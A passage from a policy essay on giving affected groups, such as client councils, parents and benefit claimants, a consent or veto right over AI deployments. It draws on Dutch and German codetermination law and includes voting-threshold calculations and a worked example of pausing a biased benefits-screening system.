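Client councils can also take the initiative. If the institution rejects their written advice on a matter that needs their consent, they can ask the committee to rule that the institution must follow it. A patients' council could use this procedure to try to obtain a log of who used the dosing software, whereas a German works council cannot use number 6 to demand one.

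The Dutch school law (reprinted in Onderwijsgeschillen's *Zakboek Medezeggenschap*, 2024) gives staff half the seats on a school's council. In secondary schools, parents and pupils split the other half equally and elect their representatives by secret ballot. The school needs the council's consent to change its curriculum or its teaching and examination rules, so it might need consent to have AI grade exams. If too few parents are willing to serve, pupils can take their seats, and vice versa. The law allows for this shortage because parents, unlike most employees, have no paid hours for council work.

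### What would trigger the right

The German suitability test doesn't require anyone to prove what the operator intends, and this feature would transfer well. A public version could require consent for any system able to influence a decision about someone's benefits, credit, housing or medical treatment. The ability to monitor people would be a poor trigger for consent outside the workplace, because almost every website can do it.

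The trigger has to apply to particular uses of a model, because a general-purpose model can influence any of these decisions. A trigger based on ability alone would cover every use, including writing birthday cards. The city that screens benefit applications would need consent, but the company that makes the model would not need it merely to offer the model.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research, mainly to keep it out of weapons and mass surveillance. Researchers could still investigate and publish what they liked. The veto would apply only above thresholds fixed in advance. In one example, the research must have a direct application to autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and meet at least one of three other conditions: a defence agency funded it, defence organisations approached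 the researcher, or the publication discusses weapons.

Narrow thresholds protect ordinary research from arbitrary refusals but are easy to avoid. A laboratory with civilian funding could omit any mention of weapons from its paper and later sell the same software to an army.

Vague triggers also lead to disputes about whether a right applies. Luijendijk and Groen (2025) discuss a Dutch care institution that wanted to move three groups of six clients between houses on the same site. The client council said it had a right to advise on the move, and the institution replied that the move was not "far-reaching" enough. The national disputes committee and the appeal court reached different conclusions. If moving 18 people can cause that much argument, a right over "significant" changes to an AI model could lead to years of legal disputes. A list of covered uses would be cruder but more predictable.

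### Who would vote

A works council has a clearly defined electorate, because the employer knows who works there and most employees stay long enough to judge the people they elected. A care home or school is similar. A city has a list of benefit recipients, but the people its software wrongly rejected are not on it. The electorate for a veto over that software would have to include recent applicants, many of whom deal with the office only once and may have little interest in an election held a year later.

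Other publics have no list. For AI in public spaces, *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give rights to the people affected by a system's representations and uses, with particular attention to groups that bear more of the burden. The principle is fair, but nobody keeps a register of the people who pass through a public space. Cohen and Suzor (2024) explain in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public affected by general-purpose models keeps changing as people find new uses for them.

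One way to avoid choosing representatives is to ask everyone affected. Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose that an AI system should affect only people who have explicitly approved it. The operator first publishes a statement of the system's purpose, data, risks and expected effects. The people affected then approve or reject the system for a limited period, and are paid for the effort of understanding it. They can complain if a system they never approved affects them, or if an approved one affects them in a way they did not agree to.

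The two researchers give the example of a teacher who wants to use a language model for quizzes and grading. Parents decide for their children, and the approval might last one school year. If some parents refuse, the teacher can do without the model or add a second model, from another company, that reflects different values. The second option would not satisfy parents who want no AI in the classroom.

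Approval from every individual is hard to obtain in large groups. If each family independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous approval is 78 percent for a class of 25, 37 percent for 100 families, and practically zero for 1,000. Hodel and Kotut call their ideal "practically infeasible" and offer it as a contrast to rules that treat one system as suitable for everyone. They suggest measuring the share of affected people who approve, but do not say how large it must be. If approval from only part of the group is enough, some people have to live with a system they rejected, as they do under an elected council.

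*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI will affect everyone, so everyone needs a say in decisions about it. It favours arrangements in which citizens share in decisions, help set the agenda and keep meeting over months or years. Continued meetings suit AI systems that change after approval, since a one-off citizens' jury would have disbanded before the first update. But only a few people can meet every month, so even this model needs representatives.

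Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most at risk to lead. Their sample committee for a university has three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer, and needs five of eight votes to block a project. The community representatives can start a procedure, but they need at least three other votes to block a project. The other six members can block one without them. This gives communities much less power than the direct veto the paper calls for elsewhere.

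In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that existing local institutions, such as American tribal governments and tenant councils, should be able to authorise or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains. A tenant council knows its members and may already negotiate with the landlord, so it could judge software that screens rental applications. But it represents current tenants, much as a works council represents current employees, and the software would mostly harm applicants who were refused a flat.

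An electorate is easiest to define where an institution has a lasting relationship with the people its AI affects. Consumer associations may represent credit applicants better than an elected council would, because they can act for people who have not met each other. It is hard to see who could veto a chatbot on behalf of all its users.

### What happens until they agree

Under Section 87, a system stays off while the two sides negotiate. The same default makes sense for a new public system, since people do not yet depend on it. Stopping a running system can hurt the people the right is meant to protect, such as when a city has no other way to pay benefits on time.

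The operator should therefore have a fallback ready before it gets consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar fallback for AI chips that enforce rules agreed between states. If the current rules expire and nobody agrees on new ones, the chips return to a more restrictive baseline. A city's baseline could be caseworkers who decide without the software. The city would have to keep enough of them, which would reduce the savings that made the software attractive.

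A body for resolving deadlocks could also be carried over from the workplace fairly easily. The German conciliation committee seems a better model for AI than the Dutch care committee, because it can write its own compromise when the two sides disagree about conditions such as who sees a risk score. A committee for AI would need access to a technical expert, which neither model guarantees.

Such a body can take months to rule. In Landelijke Commissie van Vertrouwenslieden's *Uitspraak 2024-005* (2024), a care institution asked on 19 April 2024 for permission to dissolve its client council, and the council brought its own dispute a day later. The national committee ruled on 23 July, 95 days after the first request. One case doesn't show how long rulings usually take, but if an AI system worth 50,000 euros a day to its operator were shut down for that long, the operator would lose 4.75 million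 euros.

Dangerous systems need a quicker procedure, similar to the safety stop in Swedish labour law. A safety representative works near the machine and may see the danger directly, but a member of a claimants' council doesn't see the software and learns about problems from complaints, usually after the harm has begun. An emergency stop for the public would therefore depend on a good complaints service and a review body that can examine an AI system within days.

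### How many members it should take

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory to the control of AI. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. But council members may also want the same thing and notice different things, in which case the voting rule determines which mistakes the council makes.

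Suppose a council has five members, any one of whom can stop an AI system. Each member objects to a dangerous system with a probability of 0.7 and to a safe one with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. All five miss a dangerous system with a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, so the council stops 99.8 percent of dangerous systems. But all five approve a safe system with a probability of only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the council also stops 67 percent of safe systems.

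If a stop requires *k* of five votes, its probability is the sum of C(5, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ for *j* from *k* to 5. C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from five, and *p* is the probability that a member votes to stop, which is 0.7 for a dangerous system and 0.2 for a safe one. The first two columns of results in the table come from this formula.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangers caught | Safe systems stopped | Dangers caught, shared blind spot | Safe systems stopped, shared scare |
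|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% | 26% | 80% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 6% | 79% | 11% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 41% | 10% |

If 20 of 1,000 proposed systems are dangerous, a five-member council in which any member can stop a system would catch all or nearly all the dangerous ones, but would also stop about 659 safe ones. If stopping a system took a majority of three, the council would catch about 17 dangerous systems and stop 57 safe ones. If all five had to agree to stop a system, the council would stop hardly any safe ones, but 16 or 17 dangerous ones would go into use. With the same error rates, the five-of-eight rule that Sahoo and colleagues suggest would catch 81 percent of dangerous systems and stop 1 percent of safe ones.

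The last two columns drop the assumption that members spot dangers independently. Suppose the provider's documents hide one danger in five so well that no member can spot it. Each member still recognises 70 percent of all dangers, because they recognise 87.5 percent of the rest. A council in which one vote is enough catches only 80 percent of dangers, and adding members would not raise that figure. A council that needs a majority of three votes loses only five percentage points. A council that needs unanimity catches more than before, since members who miss the same dangers also tend to recognise the same ones.

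Members can also wrongly object to the same system for the same reason. The last column shows the case where an alarming news story leads all five to object to the same 10 percent of safe systems, while each still objects to 20 percent of safe systems overall. Even if a veto requires a unanimous vote, they then stop 10 percent of safe systems.

A council whose members all rely on the operator's fact sheet may therefore protect people much less than you would expect from its voting rule. Choosing members with different sources of information, such as a claimant, a caseworker and an outside tester, would help. The rule can also require more votes for longer stops, for example two for a pause of a few days and three for a lasting refusal.

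These error rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any council. Error rates also make sense only if the members disagree about a fact. If members agree that a system makes three errors in a hundred but disagree about whether that is acceptable, neither side is making a mistake that a different voting rule could correct.

### Who pays, and what a refusal is worth

Like a German employer, a Dutch care institution pays the necessary costs of its council, including training, independent support and taking a dispute to the committee. It does not have to pay for the council's lawyer in such a dispute unless the two sides agree to it, so an institution with its own lawyers may have an advantage.

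A city could pay for a claimants' council in the same way. A chatbot used by thousands of companies has no single deployer to bill. Cohen and Suzor expect that firms that want more participation will have to cover people's direct costs and invest in their ability to organise. A levy on providers could fund this. A public body should distribute the money, because a council that negotiates its budget with the company it checks could become dependent on that company, as happened in an extreme form with Volkswagen's bonuses.

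Small councils could also share experts. A national pool of testers could examine a model once and give the results to every city that uses it. The testers would still lack a legal right to examine the provider's model, and labour law has not created such a right either.

Enforcement could follow the workplace rule that employees need not obey instructions based on a system introduced without the works council's consent. An authority that used an unapproved system would have to decide the case again without it. Each rejected applicant could invoke this rule, so enforcement would not depend on whether the council could afford a lawsuit. The rule would not help against a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, since there is no official decision to repeat.

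Organisations sometimes abandon an AI system even when no one has a legal right to veto it. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists stakeholder feedback and collective action among the factors that can lead to abandonment. It also notes that many organisations may consult only people with a commercial interest in the system. A legal veto would matter most to the people they don't consult.

### Reaching the company behind the model

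All of these measures are effective against a deployer such as a city or a bank. But to stop a model at the company that provides it, representatives need power inside that company, a contract with it or a law that covers it.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* aims to give stakeholders power inside the company through a council of experts and members of the public who take turns serving. The council could hold a seat on the board, which the proposal describes as an extension of codetermination. However, this would extend only the employee board seats part of codetermination, and a single board member can be outvoted on any decision. The proposal also says that the council's decisions "may or may not be binding".

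Its stronger idea is a golden share, a special share held by an outside organisation that could pull "the emergency brake" if the company violated its mission in specified ways. This could stop a model for every customer at once. The proposal also includes juries of experts to rate how serious safety test results are, and a company could make a high enough rating one of the grounds for using the share. The main weakness is that the company has to create all this voluntarily. A company that expects the share to be used against it has the most reason not to create one, or to define the violations so narrowly that they never occur.

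*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes writing affected communities' participation into contracts, purchasing rules or regulation. Paid steering bodies from those communities would have authority over what testers examine and what results a system must achieve before deployment. A large public buyer could demand this from a provider anywhere in the world, but a small town might find that no provider accepts its terms.

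In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose laws that would give stakeholder groups a veto over high-risk uses of AI and, after two years of preparation, let safety committees order shutdowns in areas such as automated political advertising. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose legitimate community representatives and that the plan has limited means to make powerful companies comply.

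Sahoo and colleagues support their plan with a small mathematical model in which responsibility weakens as more organisations share it. With their default settings and six organisations, only 13 percent of responsibility is enforceable, compared with 100 percent under a veto. But the 100 percent is assumed, so the model cannot show that a real veto would be enforceable. Their better evidence is the ethics boards that must approve medical research on people in the United States and can block a study before it starts. Even these boards protect only the participants and have no say over how others later use the findings.

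### The main objections

The most obvious objection is that many vetoes may block everything. Suppose ten groups must all agree and each refuses 5 percent of harmless systems. If they decide independently, only 60 percent get through. If stopping a system takes three refusals, 99 percent get through, but a group that alone bears a serious harm may be unable to block the system that causes it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* records the opposite view, that development with possibly existential consequences should need every major party's consent.

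For ordinary uses, it is better to limit each veto to one deployer. If claimants in one city refuse a screening system, other cities can still use it, and their experience may persuade the first city to reconsider. Vetoes accumulate only when several groups can stop the same system, which is a good reason to be much more cautious about vetoes over models than over particular uses.

Providers may also move abroad, or decide not to sell in a country where residents can refuse their products. Sahoo and colleagues answer a related worry about competitiveness by arguing that a universal veto would burden everyone equally. No such universal rule exists, and they accept that websites that distribute models cannot enforce restrictions on users outside their jurisdiction. A veto over deployers is less vulnerable to relocation, because a city cannot move its benefits office abroad and would have to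 stop using the model wherever the provider is based. But if the provider withdraws from the country, people there also lose the uses they wanted.

The objection that one group would decide for all users is harder to answer. Suppose parents reject a school's AI assistant because it stores pupils' questions, but a blind pupil relies on it to describe pictures. The parents may be a majority and still have less at stake than the pupil. A council can reduce such conflicts by refusing one function instead of the whole system, or by letting individuals opt in. Neither is possible with a system that has to treat everyone alike, such as software that ranks people on a waiting list.

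Elections do not solve this problem, because a minority can lose every vote. Under the Dutch care law, a representative group of clients can ask the committee to have their council dissolved if it persistently fails to represent their common interests. This can remove a bad council, but it does not help a minority whose interests differ from the common interests that a good council represents. A right to sue over discrimination may help that minority more than a seat on the council.

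### A benefits-screening system, from complaint to restart

Suppose a European city uses software to decide which benefit applications need a fraud check. The city's IT department wrote the software, which sends each application to a language model that an American company runs. A flagged application takes six weeks longer. A new law gives applicants a five-member council, modelled on the Dutch client councils, with the right to consent. The council approved the software a year ago.

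On day 1, an applicant with a foreign birth certificate complains about the delay. The council asks the city for figures and receives them a week later. Of 2,000 applications in the past month, 400 included foreign documents, and the software flagged 96 of them, or 24 percent. It flagged 104 of the other 1,600, or 6.5 percent. The difference might have an innocent cause, since foreign documents can be harder to verify.

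Two members think the figures justify an emergency stop, and the council's rules require only two votes. On day 8 the city switches off the flagging function. Applications still reach the caseworkers, who use the old rules to choose which ones to check. If the software saved ten minutes per application, the city needs about 333 extra hours of work a month, or roughly two full-time employees. The American company loses a little business and continues to serve its other customers.

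A public review body has three working days to decide whether the pause may continue. Under the earlier stopping rule, even a moderate suspicion of discrimination is enough to continue it, because a pause does little harm compared with six-week delays for people who may have no other income. The body upholds the pause and assigns an expert.

The expert runs 500 old applications through the software twice, once with a domestic birth certificate and once with a foreign one, changing nothing else. The software flags 35 of the domestic versions and 115 of the foreign ones, a gap of 16 percentage points that the applicants' circumstances cannot explain. The expert then finds that the city had instructed the model to look for "unusual documents". Without that phrase, the software flags 30 domestic versions and 55 foreign ones, and the gap falls to five points. The city's instruction therefore caused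 most of the gap, but some of it seems to come from the model.

These two causes call for different orders.

| Order | Whom it reaches | Who can issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flagging function off | City | Council, then review body |
| Hand over figures and logs | City | Council, or a court if the city refuses |
| Decide flagged applications again without the software | City | Court, at an applicant's request |
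| Stop sending applicants' data to the model | City | Data protection authority |
| Explain or correct the model's behaviour | Provider, if the contract requires it | City, as a customer |
| Restrict or withdraw the model in the EU | Provider | European Commission |

The first three orders depend on the new law and would work even if the provider never responded. The council has no direct claim against the provider. Under the cascade that Hodel and Kotut propose, the city would pass the complaint on, because it operates the screening software but is also affected by the model inside it. One city is a small customer, so the provider may only promise to look into the complaint. The council can also send the test results to the Commission. A five-point gap in one city's software is unlikely to lead to a Europe-wide withdrawal, but similar results from fifty cities might at least start an inquiry.

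The city can solve its own problem sooner by switching models. On day 40, the expert repeats the test with another company's model and finds a one-point gap, which could be chance. The city proposes restarting with this model and without the phrase about unusual documents.

Three of the five members want conditions. The city must publish the share of flagged applications for each group every month, and no application may wait more than two weeks because of a flag. The city accepts the first condition but says it has too few investigators for the second. The dispute goes to a committee with one member chosen by each side and a third chosen by those two. On day 75 the committee sets the limit at three weeks, and the city switches the function back on.

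By then, caseworkers have also reviewed the 96 flagged applications with foreign documents and paid the applicants who were entitled to benefits. The council's consent covers only the tested version of the new model. When the provider replaces that version, the city has to run the 500 pairs of applications through the replacement before it can switch.
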